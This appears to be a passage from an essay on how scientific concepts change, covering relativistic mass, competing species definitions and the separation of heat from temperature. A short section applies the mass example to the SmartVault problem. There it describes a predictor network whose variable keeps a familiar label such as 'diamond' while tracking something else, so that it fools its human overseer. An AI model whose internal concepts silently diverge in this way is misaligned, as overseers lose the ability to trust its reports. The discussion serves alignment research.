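$$F_{\text{along}} = \gamma^3ma, \qquad F_{\text{across}} = \gamma ma.$$

At $0.6c$, speeding a body up takes about 1.95 times the force that Newton's law predicts, while turning it takes 1.25 times. A fast body's resistance to acceleration therefore depends on the direction of the force relative to its motion. In 1905 Einstein defined a "longitudinal" mass for acceleration along the motion and a "transverse" mass for acceleration perpendicular to it, though he later avoided both.

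### Two lumps of clay

The other properties come apart when two bodies form a system. In Oregon State University's *Mass isn't Conserved*, two lumps of clay, each of mass $m$, collide head-on at $0.6c$ and stick together. Each lump has an energy of $1.25mc^2$ and a momentum of $0.75mc$. The momenta point in opposite directions and cancel, so the pair has energy $2.5mc^2$ and no momentum. Its invariant mass $M$ is given by

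$$(2.5mc^2)^2 = 0 + (Mc^2)^2, \qquad M = 2.5m.$$

The combined lump has a mass of $2.5m$, although it was made from two lumps of mass $m$. The collision heated the clay, and clay has more mass when it is hot than when it is cold.

But the calculation used only the energy and momentum of the pair, which the collision did not change. The two lumps therefore already had a joint invariant mass of $2.5m$ before they collided, when nothing had heated up. Coffey makes the same point with eight particles that fly apart from a common centre and never collide. The mass of that system also exceeds the sum of the particles' masses.

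Now suppose an observer travels with one of the lumps. To this observer that lump is at rest, and the other approaches at about $0.88c$, with a Lorentz factor of 2.125. The relativistic masses add up to $3.125m$, whereas an observer watching the lumps meet in the middle gets $2.5m$. The two observers still agree about the invariant mass of the pair, because the first observer finds a total momentum of $1.875mc$, and

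$$\sqrt{3.125^2 - 1.875^2} = 2.5.$$

There is a third candidate for Newton's mass, which is the sum of the invariant masses of a body's parts. No quantity has all four properties:

| | Invariant mass | Relativistic mass | Sum of the parts' invariant masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures resistance to acceleration | At low speed | At low speed, or for a sideways push | Only if the body and its parts move slowly |
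| Same for every observer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conserved in an isolated system | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adds up over parts | No | Yes | Yes |

At everyday speeds the difference is too small to notice. If two one-tonne cars crash head-on at 30 metres per second, the extra mass is about a hundredth of a microgram. The difference is large inside protons and neutrons, which supply more than 99 per cent of the mass of ordinary matter. They consist of gluons, which have no mass, and quarks, whose masses add up to only a small fraction of the mass of the proton or neutron they form.

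Physicists can seem to contradict each other when they use one word for different quantities. Frank Wilczek wrote in Physics Today's *Whence the force of F = ma* that the conservation of mass is "drastically false", and used the proton as his example. Durham (2005), in *Of mass and reference frames*, replied that mass is conserved if it means the magnitude of the four-momentum, a quantity that combines energy and momentum. Both are right, because the total mass of the separate parts can change while the invariant mass of an isolated system stays the same.

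### Whether Newton's physics follows from Einstein's

At speeds far below that of light, the relativistic formulas turn into Newton's. Expanding the Lorentz factor gives

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{v^2}{2c^2} + \frac{3v^4}{8c^4} + \dots$$

A body's kinetic energy is its total energy minus the $mc^2$ it has at rest, so

$$(\gamma - 1)mc^2 = \frac{1}{2}mv^2\left(1 + \frac{3v^2}{4c^2} + \dots\right).$$

The first term is Newton's formula. For Mercury, the fastest planet, $\gamma$ differs from 1 by about one part in 80 million. Physicists usually conclude that Newton's mechanics is a limiting case of relativity, and Rivadulla quotes several who say so, including Einstein.

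In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn called this derivation "spurious". He argued, in a passage quoted in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017), that the final formulas look like Newton's but still contain Einstein's concepts. Restricting the speed makes $\gamma$ nearly 1 without changing what $m$ stands for. Kuhn wrote that "Newtonian mass is conserved; Einsteinian is convertible with energy", and that the two must not be taken to be the same even at low speeds, where people can measure both in the same way. Turning the results into Newton's laws would require redefining the symbols, which the mathematics of the limit does not do.

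Feyerabend drew a different contrast, between classical mass as a property of the body itself and relativistic mass as a relation between the body and a frame of reference. He thought that any exact definition of the classical concept in relativistic terms would imply that light travels infinitely fast.

Rivadulla replies that both philosophers chose the wrong relativistic quantity. Invariant mass is as much a property of the body as Newton's mass was, and every observer gets the same value for it. He argues that relativistic mass is an unnecessary way of writing $\gamma m$, and cites the physicist Lev Okun's observation that leading physics journals do not use it. He also quotes a 1948 letter in which Einstein called it "not proper" to speak of the relativistic mass of a moving body, because nobody could define it clearly. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, objects that a common English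 translation makes the letter more absolute than the German, but the version he prefers also contains the words "not proper".

This is a better answer to Feyerabend than to Kuhn. Invariant mass is not additive over a body's parts, and no choice of words will make it so. Rivadulla also argues that $m$ is always proportional to force divided by acceleration, since $\gamma$ is a pure number. But the factor relating them changes with the body's speed and the direction of the force, so it isn't the constant that Newton's law requires.

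Kuhn's contrast needs correcting too. Coffey reports Lange's view that nothing physical turns into mass or out of it when bodies collide. On this view, the total goes from $2m$ to $2.5m$ because we describe the lumps of clay separately before they meet and together afterwards. Coffey criticises Lange's account, but agrees that mass and energy are not two forms of the same thing. If they are right, Kuhn should have said that mass is additive in Newtonian theory but not in relativity. This would fit his remark in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that the new symbols distinguish situations the old vocabulary treated as the same. In Newtonian theory, a pair of lumps has mass $2m$ whether they are resting side by side or rushing together, but in relativity the pair has more mass when they are rushing together.

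Even in this form, the argument shows that the two theories describe mass differently. It doesn't yet show that they describe different things, because people can disagree about the properties of a single object. Masses add up exactly at all speeds in Newton's theory but not in relativity, which could be an ordinary contradiction about one quantity.

### Field's partial denotation

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both proper mass and relativistic mass, and that there was often no fact about which of them Newton meant. On Kitcher's account, "dephlogisticated air" could refer to oxygen in one sentence and to nothing in the next, whereas on Field's account a single use of "mass" could partially denote both quantities.

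Field gives a simpler example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000). Before Newton, people did not distinguish a body's mass from its weight, so "heavier than" could have meant either "has more mass than" or "has more weight than". The two comparisons nearly always agree at the surface of the earth. But 10 kilograms of iron on the Moon has more mass than 5 kilograms on the earth and weighs only about a third as much. Field thinks there is no fact about which of these would have been "heavier" in the old sense. If one thing had both more mass and more weight than another, however, it was determinately heavier. Saying that the old phrase referred to nothing would imply that nobody before Newton had ever truly called one thing heavier than another, which Field finds hard to accept.

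The method is to read a sentence both ways. It is true if it comes out true on both readings, and false if it comes out false on both. Otherwise it is neither. Applied to sentences that a Newtonian would have accepted, it gives these results:

| Newtonian sentence | Read as invariant mass | Read as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sun has more mass than the earth | True | True | True |
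| A body's mass is the same for every observer | True | False | Neither |
| The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts | False | True | Neither |
| Force equals mass times acceleration at every speed | False | False | False |

The second and third sentences joined with "and" make a false sentence, because one half is false on each reading. So Field can say that Newton's theory as a whole was false while still holding that the sentence about the sun and the earth is true.

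The last row also depends on wording. Newtonians could equally say that force is the rate at which mass times velocity changes, because they take a body's mass to be constant. That version is true if "mass" means relativistic mass and false if it means invariant mass, so it counts as neither true nor false. Two statements that any Newtonian would have called equivalent therefore get different verdicts. This suggests how much a later theory can reveal in a sentence that its author could not see.

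Field calls it "beyond belief" that "heavier than" always stood for one of the two relations and we cannot find out which, as some philosophers would say. People applied the phrase almost entirely to objects on which both readings agree, so it is hard to see what could have made it stand for one relation rather than the other. The same is true of "mass". Even if the word got its reference from samples, as the causal account holds, all the samples moved too slowly to distinguish the two readings.

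Field thinks our own words may be in the same position as Newton's "mass". Physicists describe gravity with quantities that many of them expect to make no sense at very small scales, and he suspects that terms for these quantities neither refer straightforwardly nor fail to refer. In other cases we may have no such warning, because "for all we know", he writes, future physicists will find distinctions that we miss. A person asking a more capable AI a question could be using a word whose reference is divided without knowing it, as Newton may have been.

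### Earman and Fine's reply

John Earman and Arthur Fine answered Field in 1977. They held that there was "strong evidence" (quoted in Rivadulla) that the Newtonian term "mass" denotes proper mass. On that view, Newton was referring to this invariant mass but was wrong about some of its properties.

One way to support this is to look again at momentum. Newton's rule that momentum is mass times velocity seems to favour relativistic mass, since $p = \gamma mv$. But in the four-dimensional form of relativity, a body's energy and momentum make up one four-momentum $P$, and

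$$P = mU, \qquad U = \gamma(c, v).$$

Here $m$ is the invariant mass and $U$ is the four-velocity, whose second part, $\gamma v$, is the distance the body covers per second on a clock that travels with it. For a lump of clay moving at $0.6c$, $\gamma v$ is $0.75c$, and multiplying it by $m$ gives the right momentum. The factor $\gamma$ is now part of the velocity, so Newton's rule holds for invariant mass.

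Field could answer that this moves the indeterminacy into another word. Newton's "velocity" could mean distance per second on the observer's clock or on the body's, and he had no reason to choose because he thought all clocks agreed. In his later paper, Field allows the readings of different words to depend on each other, which would fit this case. A Newtonian's "momentum is mass times velocity" would be true if relativistic mass is paired with velocity on the observer's clock, or invariant mass with velocity on the body's clock, but not if the pairs are mixed.

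For single particles, Earman and Fine still seem to have the better case. Newtonians treated mass as something a body has by itself, and relativistic mass lacks that character. Composite bodies are more difficult. Okun (2001), in *Photons, Clocks, Gravity and the Concept of Mass*, says that mass in relativity is neither additive nor a measure of the amount of matter. Heating a sealed flask of gas raises its invariant mass although no matter has entered. Newton defined mass as quantity of matter, so he might have refused to call this an increase in mass, or he might have given up his definition.

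### Norton's dense and sparse spaces

According to Norton, whether such differences matter depends on what else the word could have referred to. He thinks of a term's possible referents as a space that may be sparse or dense. Suppose somebody estimates the number of coins in a bag by weighing them, and each coin weighs about 5 grams. Totals of 49 and 51 grams both mean ten coins, because a bag can't hold 9.8 or 10.2 coins. Whole numbers are sparse enough that a small error doesn't change the answer. Fractions are dense, so a slight change in the formula picks out a different number, as with 22/7 and 355/113, which are both close to $\pi$.

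In a sparse space, people can be wrong about a thing and still refer to it. Norton points out that Jews, Christians and Muslims describe Jerusalem in ways that rest on contradictory beliefs, but they mean the same city because no other city nearby would fit most of what each group says. In a dense space, a small change in a description would make it refer to something else.

He applies this to mass by considering bodies that both theories describe well. Newton's theory and Einstein's assign the Moon the same mass and use it in the same laws, apart from scarcely measurable differences. If the space is sparse, both theories refer to the Moon's actual mass, and their disagreement about conservation concerns the same quantity. If the space is dense, any difference in the properties that the theories assign shifts the reference to a neighbouring quantity, as Kuhn and Feyerabend supposed.

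Norton thinks this choice follows from a prior view of science. Realists expect the world to contain few quantities that would fit the term, while someone who thinks a theory partly constructs its objects can always construct another similar one. He therefore expects no resolution as long as the two sides hold these different views of science. The choice does not depend on whether terms refer through descriptions or through samples. A wrong description can still pick out the right thing if there is only one candidate, and pointing at a sample can fail if there are many.

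But we can partly settle the question for a particular word by counting the candidates in the newer theory. "Earth" has only one, so Norton seems right that Copernicus and his opponents were talking about the same planet. For "mass", relativity provides at least two quantities, which agree at low speeds but differ at high ones. That is more than Norton's sparse case allows but far fewer than a dense space would contain, and Field's method suits this situation.

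Having many candidates need not be a problem either. If the SmartVault's predictor has a variable for every point in space, countless slightly different collections of points could count as the diamond, depending on which atoms at its surface they include. If a thief took the stone, they would all leave the vault, so the owner would get the same answer from each. Multiple candidates are a problem when they agree in ordinary cases but disagree in the case the owner is asking about.

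### When a label stays and its meaning changes

Christiano and colleagues worry that the network that best predicts the camera footage may have no variable for the diamond. They add in a note that the network might instead keep a familiar variable but change its meaning, which they call just as bad, or worse if the human does not notice.

The lumps of clay show why a familiar label could be worse than an unfamiliar one. Suppose an engineer in 1890 adopts a network that predicts collisions perfectly and has a variable labelled "mass". For two one-kilogram lumps, each moving towards the other at $0.6c$, the variable's value is 2.5 kilograms. The engineer, who believes that masses add up, would conclude that there was another half-kilogram of clay. If the variable had an unfamiliar name, the engineer would at least know to ask what it meant.

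Checking the variable against ordinary objects would not expose the change, because at ordinary speeds the old and new meanings give the same readings. A vault's owner could have the same trouble with a variable labelled "diamond". It might be right in every case the owner knows how to check and still respond to a fake that no jeweller could detect. People eventually detected the difference for mass by accelerating particles to speeds at which Newton's predictions failed. The owner would need a similar test, in which the two meanings of "diamond" give different answers and the right answer is known.

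### What is this particle's mass?

Suppose a Newtonian physicist asks for the mass of an electron moving at $0.99c$. A particle physicist today would say about $9.1 \times 10^{-31}$ kilograms. That is true, but the Newtonian would put the figure into $F = ma$ and predict a force about 7 times too small for turning the electron and about 350 times too small for speeding it up.

Giving the relativistic mass, about $6.5 \times 10^{-30}$ kilograms, would correct the first prediction but leave the second about 50 times too small. It would also suggest that the electron itself had changed, although an observer travelling alongside it would find nothing unusual.

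A better answer would be: "The mass is $9.1 \times 10^{-31}$ kilograms for every observer, at any speed. But your law of acceleration fails for something this fast. You will need about 7 times the force you expect to turn it, and about 350 times the force you expect to speed it up. And if you have several of these, you can't get the mass of the group by adding their masses."

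## Species, one concept that became several

Physicists had at least two quantities that could replace Newton's mass, and most of them settled on invariant mass. Biologists have several replacements for the old concept of a species and use all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, the biological literature contains over twenty prominent definitions, and some of them sort the same organisms into different species.

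### Why biologists gave up essences

Before Darwin, many naturalists thought that God had created each species with an essence, a property shared by all its members and nothing else. They could recognise a species by several signs, since its members looked alike, bred with one another and came from the same stock. As long as these signs agreed, as the properties of mass did in Newton's theory, nobody had to decide which one made a group a species.

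The signs sometimes conflicted. John Ray and the Comte de Buffon had held that two animals belong to different species if their offspring are sterile. In an 1856 letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker, Darwin joked that some naturalists thought sterility "an unfailing test" and others thought it "not worth a farthing". He blamed the disagreement on "trying to define the indefinable". In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he gave counterexamples to the sterility test and concluded that no clear line separates species from varieties.

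Even Carl Linnaeus, whose two-part Latin names biologists still use, failed to find the essences of species. Evolution explains why they are hard to find. A trait shared by every member of a species can disappear through mutation in the next generation, and a trait unique to one species can evolve again in another, as opposable thumbs did in primates and pandas.

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull proposed that a species is more like one large family than like gold, because its members belong to it by descent. On this view, an animal on another planet could match a tiger gene for gene and still not be a tiger, whereas the simple causal account of reference implies that it would be one.

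### Three tests and where they disagree

Most of the argument concerns three concepts:

| Concept | Organisms belong to one species if |
|---|---|
| Biological | they can interbreed and produce fertile offspring |
| Phylogenetic | they share a unique ancestry, which some biologists detect by a feature that no other group has |
| Ecological | they share a distinct niche, where natural selection keeps them alike |

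The tests often agree, because populations that stop interbreeding tend to develop their own features and ways of life. But some organisms, such as certain all-female lizards, reproduce without mating. By the biological test these lizards form no species, although they have an ancestry and a niche like other lizards. Most reproduction on Earth is asexual, so a biologist who accepts only this test has to say that most organisms belong to no species.

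Ring species cause a different difficulty. A chain of populations spreads around a barrier, such as a mountain range, until its two ends meet. Write $A \sim B$ when members of $A$ and $B$ can interbreed. In a ring of four populations,

$$A \sim B, \quad B \sim C, \quad C \sim D, \quad \text{but not } A \sim D.$$

Nobody can sort these populations into species so that two populations share a species exactly when they can interbreed. Treating all four as one species groups $A$ with $D$, which cannot interbreed, and any division separates neighbours that can. Biologists can treat the ring as one species because genes can still travel from $A$ to $D$ through the populations between them. But if $B$ and $C$ died out, $A$ and $D$ would become two species without any change in their animals.

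Bacteria are even harder to sort into species, because they reproduce by dividing but also pick up genes from their neighbours. One microbial concept puts bacteria in the same species if their genomes can recombine, and another does so if selection in a single niche holds their lineage together. The two concepts sometimes sort the same bacteria differently. Ancestry does not settle which species a bacterium belongs to either, because the genes it has picked up give different parts of its genome different family trees. Microbiologists therefore get different species depending on which genes they compare.

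Under Kuhn's no-overlap principle, one scientific community cannot use two sets of kinds that partly overlap. Biologists seem to use such kinds, and not only for bacteria. "Male" and "human" are both kinds in biology, and neither contains the other. Biologists expect different things of an animal because it is male than because it is human, so the conflicting expectations that worried Kuhn rarely arise. His principle may apply only to kinds that are meant to answer the same question, as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's categories of planet were.

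### How far the counts differ

Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, searched the literature for groups of organisms that had been classified under both a phylogenetic species concept and another concept. Biologists using the phylogenetic concept counted 48 per cent more species, with smaller populations and ranges. The difference may be smaller across all organisms, because biologists are probably more likely to reclassify a group if they suspect it contains unrecognised species.

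Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, avoided that problem by choosing 200 species at random from a list of 9,159 bird species. Taxonomists had drawn up the list under the biological concept, mostly from the birds' appearance. Three of the researchers each examined museum specimens for about a third of the sample. They divided a listed species if its populations differed in at least one clear feature of plumage or form and lived apart or met only in a narrow zone. They ignored gradual differences in size and shade, and differences between the sexes.

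On average, each listed species contained 1.97 phylogenetic species, so the whole list would contain

$$1.97 \times 9{,}159 \approx 18{,}043.$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 15,845 to 20,470. Of the listed species, 59 per cent remained single species. The rest split into an average of about 3.4 species each, and one split into 11.

The interval allows for chance in which birds each researcher drew, but it does not separate this from differences in how the researchers judged the birds. Their individual averages were 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48, which would give world totals of about 15,200, 16,200 and 22,700. Barrowclough and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three researchers' results, and each researcher had looked at different birds. But each looked at fewer than 70 species, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in how finely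 they split species.

They also collected published studies of mitochondrial DNA, which animals normally inherit from their mothers, for 437 bird species and found an average of 2.4 separate lineages per species. This average is probably too high because, as the researchers acknowledge, geneticists tend to study birds in which they already suspect interesting variation. It still supports their conclusion that the phylogenetic concept roughly doubles the number of bird species. The increase is larger than the one Agapow and colleagues found, perhaps because twentieth-century ornithologists were unusually ready to merge species. Barrowclough and colleagues blame the low count on a taxonomic tradition that did not affect most other groups of organisms.

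### One giraffe species or four

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the main international record of which species are in danger. The IUCN used to treat all giraffes as one species with nine subspecies. In August 2025 its giraffe specialists published *An evaluation of the taxonomic status of giraffe (Giraffa spp.)*, which recognises four species (the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes) and seven subspecies.

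The group used more than one species concept. Michael Brown, its co-chair, describes the method in an IUCN (2025) quarterly report. The specialists considered the giraffes' DNA, the shapes of their skulls and bones, and the rivers, rift valleys and deserts that had kept populations apart. They scored each proposed species green, yellow or red on each kind of evidence, and four lineages got green scores in several categories. Earlier researchers had proposed anything from one species to eleven.

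The biological test is less conclusive by itself. IFAW's *How new science is changing giraffe conservation* reports that giraffes of different lineages rarely interbreed in the wild, even when they live fairly close together. But many zoo giraffes are hybrids, according to Mongabay's *New study splits giraffe experts on future wild captures for zoos* (2025), so whether the test finds four species depends on whether breeding in captivity counts. Defenders of the concept usually care about what animals do in nature, and by that standard the evidence favours four.

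The decision changed how endangered giraffes look, although the animals stayed the same. As a single species, giraffes numbered more than 100,000 and were listed as "Vulnerable" on the Red List. The northern giraffe, now counted as its own species, has fewer than 10,000 animals left in the wild, which makes it one of Africa's most endangered large mammals.

The new classification also narrowed the name *Giraffa camelopardalis*, which used to mean every giraffe and now means only the northern one. Someone who read an older treaty with the new meaning in mind would conclude that it left out most of the world's giraffes. In the Convention on Migratory Species' *Proposal for a Concerted Action for the Masai Giraffe* (2025), Ethiopia dealt with this by naming all four species and setting the old and new names side by side. The specialists also merged Rothschild's giraffe, a subspecies the Red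 List had classed as Near Threatened, into the Nubian giraffe, which it had classed as Critically Endangered. A reader can no longer find out how Rothschild's giraffe is doing by looking up its current subspecies.

### Whether one concept lies behind the others

Some biologists think one of the concepts is correct. In *The intellectual vacuity of New Scientist's evolution issue* (2020), published on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne argues that the biological concept can both sort organisms and explain how species arise, against the charge that no definition can do both.

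Pluralists hold that several species concepts are equally legitimate, but they disagree about which. Philip Kitcher, whose account of Priestley's words allowed one term to refer in several ways, points out that biologists may ask how an animal's genes and development produce a trait, or why the trait evolved. He thinks the first kind of question calls for species whose members share a structure, even if they have no common history, and the second calls for lineages. Marc Ereshefsky accepts only lineages, but thinks interbreeding, ancestry and selection mark out different types of lineage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Ereshefsky here, on the grounds that taxonomists do not treat groups that merely share a structure as species.

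John Dupré accepts every grouping that Kitcher accepts and adds ones that matter to people outside biology, including cooks. One objection is that we can learn no more about biology from a cook's use of "species" than we can learn about work in physics from "How was work today?" That seems right if we want to know what biologists mean. But somebody who asks a question in everyday words may well want the cook's grouping, and in that case a biologist who answered with a lineage would be answering a different question.

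Pluralists accept many species concepts as legitimate, but only those that meet ordinary scientific standards. The biological concept, for example, assumes that only interbreeding keeps lineages stable, and biologists can test that assumption.

Kevin de Queiroz thinks the disagreement is mostly about evidence. He argues that all the concepts share the idea that a species is a separately evolving lineage of connected populations. He treats a distinct niche or an inability to breed with others as evidence that a lineage has separated, not as part of the definition of a species. Two populations may acquire these properties in any order, so biologists who look for different properties will count different numbers of species while the populations are still separating.

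This describes the giraffe decision well, since the specialists combined several kinds of evidence about the same lineages, but it does not describe the dispute about the all-female lizards. A biologist who says that the lizards do not form a species already knows how they reproduce and is making a claim about what a species is.

De Queiroz also needs a way to tell one lineage from a branch containing several. All giraffes descend from a common ancestor, so biologists have to decide when that lineage became four. They usually do this by asking whether the populations interbreed, have distinctive features or occupy different niches, and de Queiroz offers no other test. His account therefore leaves the old disagreement unresolved, as a disagreement about what counts as one lineage.

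Matthew Barker looks for unity in what species do rather than in what produces them. He suggests that the processes that hold a species together reinforce one another. In a South American plant, for example, selection favours a flower colour that attracts more pollinators, which carry genes between populations and keep the populations alike. Barker accepts that biologists still have to test whether species in general work this way.

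Ereshefsky goes further than pluralism and doubts that there is a species category at all. He accepts that *Homo sapiens* exists, but doubts that all the groups biologists call species share something that genera, the next rank up, lack. Genera are lineages too, and their members often look alike. Kyle Stanford (1995), in *For Pluralism and against Realism about Species*, likewise accepts many species concepts but rejects Kitcher's view that species are real.

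If they are right, asking how many species there are is rather like asking how many hills a county has. The ground is real, but the total depends on how deep a dip must be to separate two hills. The bird counts fit this fairly well, since the stricter test left most species unsplit and the total still doubled. W. Ford Doolittle and his colleague Novak agree that different processes produce species, but want to keep the general concept because it helps biologists organise their research. For instance, microbiologists trying to understand clusters of bacteria adapted ideas about interbreeding that zoologists had developed for animals.

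### Why the word survives

In *Quantifying the use of species concepts* (2021), Stankowski and Ravinet surveyed biologists and found that two picked at random would most likely disagree about the nature of species. The respondents used 16 different approaches, according to an article by Carl Zimmer that dsacer quotes in *What makes a species* (2024). More experienced researchers were no more likely to agree. Biologists who had similar training or studied the same organism disagreed less often. This may explain why the word causes so little trouble in daily work, since two specialists on the same beetles probably mean much the same by "species" even if a bacteriologist means something different.

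*Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes*, by Garnett and Christidis, reviewed laws and conventions on threatened species and found that most avoid the argument over how to define a species. A law can list the names of protected animals and leave it to specialists to say which animals each name covers. In the United States the law also protects subspecies and, among vertebrates, distinct populations, so officials can protect a population of bears without deciding whether it is a species. Most other countries protect only species, so a taxonomist's decision there can determine whether a population gets any protection.

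Some biologists therefore choose a concept partly for its consequences. They prefer the biological concept because the phylogenetic one produces more species, which would have to share the same limited money. Barrowclough and colleagues answer that populations have often gained protection when taxonomists promoted them from subspecies to species. Both claims could be true if the promoted populations gain at the expense of others. A better theory of evolution might predict these effects, but it could not determine which animals should get the money.

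Mass was a simpler case because physicists can convert invariant mass into relativistic mass by multiplying by $\gamma$, so someone who receives the wrong one can correct it. No formula converts a count of biological species into a count of phylogenetic ones, so someone has to re-examine the birds in the museum. Field's idea of partial denotation might suit a naturalist of 1800, whose "species" had no single modern meaning, but a biologist today can say which concept is in use. A reporter whose teachers had labelled only easy cases, such as dogs and cats, could count bacteria by any of the concepts without the owner knowing which.

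### How many species live in this forest?

If birdwatchers have recorded 150 species in a forest, applying the phylogenetic concept would probably change that figure very little, rather than raise it to about 300. The forms that Barrowclough and colleagues separated mostly live in different places, so a single forest will usually contain only one of the forms split from a given species. *Does biogeography need species* draws a related distinction between "species" as ecologists use the word for a local community and "species" as a unit in a worldwide inventory, where the units are not equivalent.

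The number of insect species is uncertain mainly because biologists have not searched enough. Barrowclough and colleagues cite an estimate that 86 per cent of the species on Earth have not yet been described. More fieldwork would help with that, but it would not by itself produce a total for the bacteria in the soil, because biologists would still have to choose how to group them.

The reason for asking matters too. A person deciding which forest to protect may care most about species that live nowhere else, and Agapow (2005), in *Species*, points out that changing the definition of a species could change which areas are rich in them. For example, if taxonomists split off a local form of a widespread bird, it becomes a species found only there.

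So a biologist might say: "There are about 150 species of birds here by any of the usual definitions. There are far more insect species than anyone has named. I can't give you one number for the bacteria until we agree on what to count. If you are choosing which forest to save, you also need to know which birds live only here, and that list does depend on the definition."

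## Heat and temperature, two quantities that were once one

A biologist who finds the word "species" too vague can specify which existing concept they mean. People who studied heat in the seventeenth century couldn't do this, because they had one concept where physicists now have two, heat and temperature, and nobody had yet described either on its own. Historians and psychologists use the term "differentiation" for the replacement of one undivided concept by two new ones.

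Amounts of heat can be added together, but temperatures cannot. *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) gives the example of pouring a cup of water at 80 °F into a cup at 100 °F. The mixture is at 90 °F, not 180 °F. Two cups of water do, however, need twice as much heat as one to warm by the same number of degrees. Modern physics has no broader concept that covers both quantities. A child who learns to tell collies from poodles can go on using "dog", but after the mid-eighteenth century no theory used the old concept of heat, which combined the two quantities.

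### One "degree of heat" in Florence

The members of the Accademia del Cimento, a small group that did experiments in Florence from 1657 to 1667, were the first to study heat systematically with thermometers. They called themselves the Experimenters. According to a 1983 analysis by the psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey, the Experimenters thought of heat as something that a source, such as a fire, sends out and a recipient takes in. In their view, this heat had a strength, which they called its degree. The degree was how hot a thing was, like modern temperature, but it also made things expand or boil, like modern heat. Carey reports that when the Experimenters related "degree of heat" to such effects, the phrase sometimes referred to temperature and sometimes to an amount of heat.

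They thought of cold in much the same way. In one experiment they pointed a curved mirror at 500 pounds of ice and put a thermometer at the focus, to see whether the mirror would concentrate the cold. The thermometer fell, but they were not certain the mirror was the cause.

Because they did not measure heat and temperature separately, they did not try to find out how one depends on the other, for instance by comparing how much heat different materials need for the same rise in temperature. Using a single quantity, degree of heat, also makes some familiar events hard to explain. When a pan of melting ice stands over a fire, the fire keeps supplying heat, but the reading of a thermometer in the slush does not rise.

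Some of what the group did fits this analysis less well. In *Heat*, Fenby (1987) describes measurements from 1667 that the group never published. To find "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", they poured molten tin into water and measured how much the water warmed. Fenby calls these the first measurements of this type known to him, and they closely resemble Black's methods a century later. But how much the water warms depends on how much tin goes in. By modern figures, 100 grams of tin at its melting point will warm a kilogram of cool water by about 2.6 °C, and 200 grams by about 5 °C, though the tin is equally hot both times. So the group was trying to find a temperature with a method that measures an amount of heat, as people with a single concept for both might.

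The Experimenters also weighed hot and cold objects to see whether heat had weight, and said of a thermometer in steady sunlight that "it is getting just as much heat as is escaping". Both are hard to do without some idea of amount. Wiser and Carey's claim is more plausible if it means that amount had no separate part in the Experimenters' theory, rather than that they never thought of it. The gaps may also have a less psychological explanation. In *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento*, Boschiero uses unpublished letters to argue that the members built only experiments they could interpret in support of their own philosophies.

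Using a single word for both quantities does not prove that people have a single concept, either. They might have no concept of amount, or they might have both concepts and wrongly believe that the two quantities always rise together. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, therefore look at the part a concept plays in a theory. If the concept is undivided, its two components never appear in separate laws, no belief relates one to the other, and people apply both unsystematically to the same events. They agree with Kuhn that such a concept is not muddled in itself and works until somebody applies it to a case where the two components conflict.

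### How Black separated them

By the 1750s experimenters had many thermometer readings but still confused heat with temperature. Everything left in one room eventually reaches the same temperature, and the Dutch professor Pieter van Musschenbroek concluded that a cubic foot of gold, air or feathers would then contain the same amount of fire. Joseph Black objected in his lectures that this confused the quantity of heat with "its general strength or intensity".

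His evidence included an experiment that Daniel Fahrenheit had already done, mixing water with mercury. In Black's worked illustration, equal volumes of water at 100 degrees and mercury at 150 degrees end up at 120 degrees, not 125. The mercury has cooled by 30 degrees and the water has warmed by only 20. If the water gained exactly the heat that the mercury lost, then

$$20\,C_{\text{water}} = 30\,C_{\text{mercury}},$$

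where $C$ is the heat that a given volume needs to warm by one degree. Mercury therefore needs two-thirds as much as water. The modern ratio is a little under half, but the reasoning is sound. It also explained why mercury placed near a fire had warmed almost twice as fast as the same volume of water. Most people had expected it to warm about 13 times more slowly, because it is about 13 times as dense.

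Melting shows the difference between heat and temperature more clearly, because ice absorbs heat as it melts without getting warmer. The accepted view was that ice at its melting point needs very little more heat to melt. Black pointed out that every thaw would then cause a sudden and terrible flood, whereas deep snow takes weeks to melt. He hung equal weights of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. In Fenby's round figures, the water warmed at 14 °F an hour and the ice took 10 hours to melt, so melting the ice took as much heat as warming the same weight of water by 140 °F.

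He also put ice into an equal weight of water at 176 °F, which is 80 °C, and ended up with water that was barely above freezing. If there is a kilogram of each, and the ice starts at 0 °C, the hot water gives off

$$1\ \text{kg} \times 4.19\ \text{kJ/(kg °C)} \times 80\ \text{°C} \approx 335\ \text{kJ}$$

by the time it has cooled to 0 °C. Melting the ice takes about 334 kJ, so almost nothing is left to warm the two kilograms of water. Someone who averaged the temperatures, which works for two lots of water, would have expected 40 °C.

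Black called the heat absorbed in melting "latent" because a thermometer did not show it. His measurements of it averaged within about 2 per cent of today's value. Latent heat also explained another of Fahrenheit's observations. Still water can cool several degrees below freezing without turning to ice, and shaking it then freezes some of it and warms the whole to the freezing point. If the water is 7 °F below freezing, only about a twentieth of it has to freeze to supply the heat.

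Black could now say that melting ice takes in heat without getting hotter, which sounds like a contradiction to anyone whose only concept is "degree of heat". He did not have to settle what heat was to say this. He leaned towards thinking it was a material substance, as Lavoisier later did with caloric, but stressed that people could measure heat whatever it was.

The old concept that combined heat and temperature survived so long partly because the two usually rise together. For equal weights of water, the hotter sample can always melt more ice.

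### Feyerabend on two temperatures

Feyerabend thought that "temperature" changed its meaning again in the nineteenth century, when physicists came to explain heat by the motion of molecules. In a simple gas, temperature $T$ is then proportional to the molecules' average energy of motion:

$$\text{average energy} = \tfrac{3}{2}kT,$$

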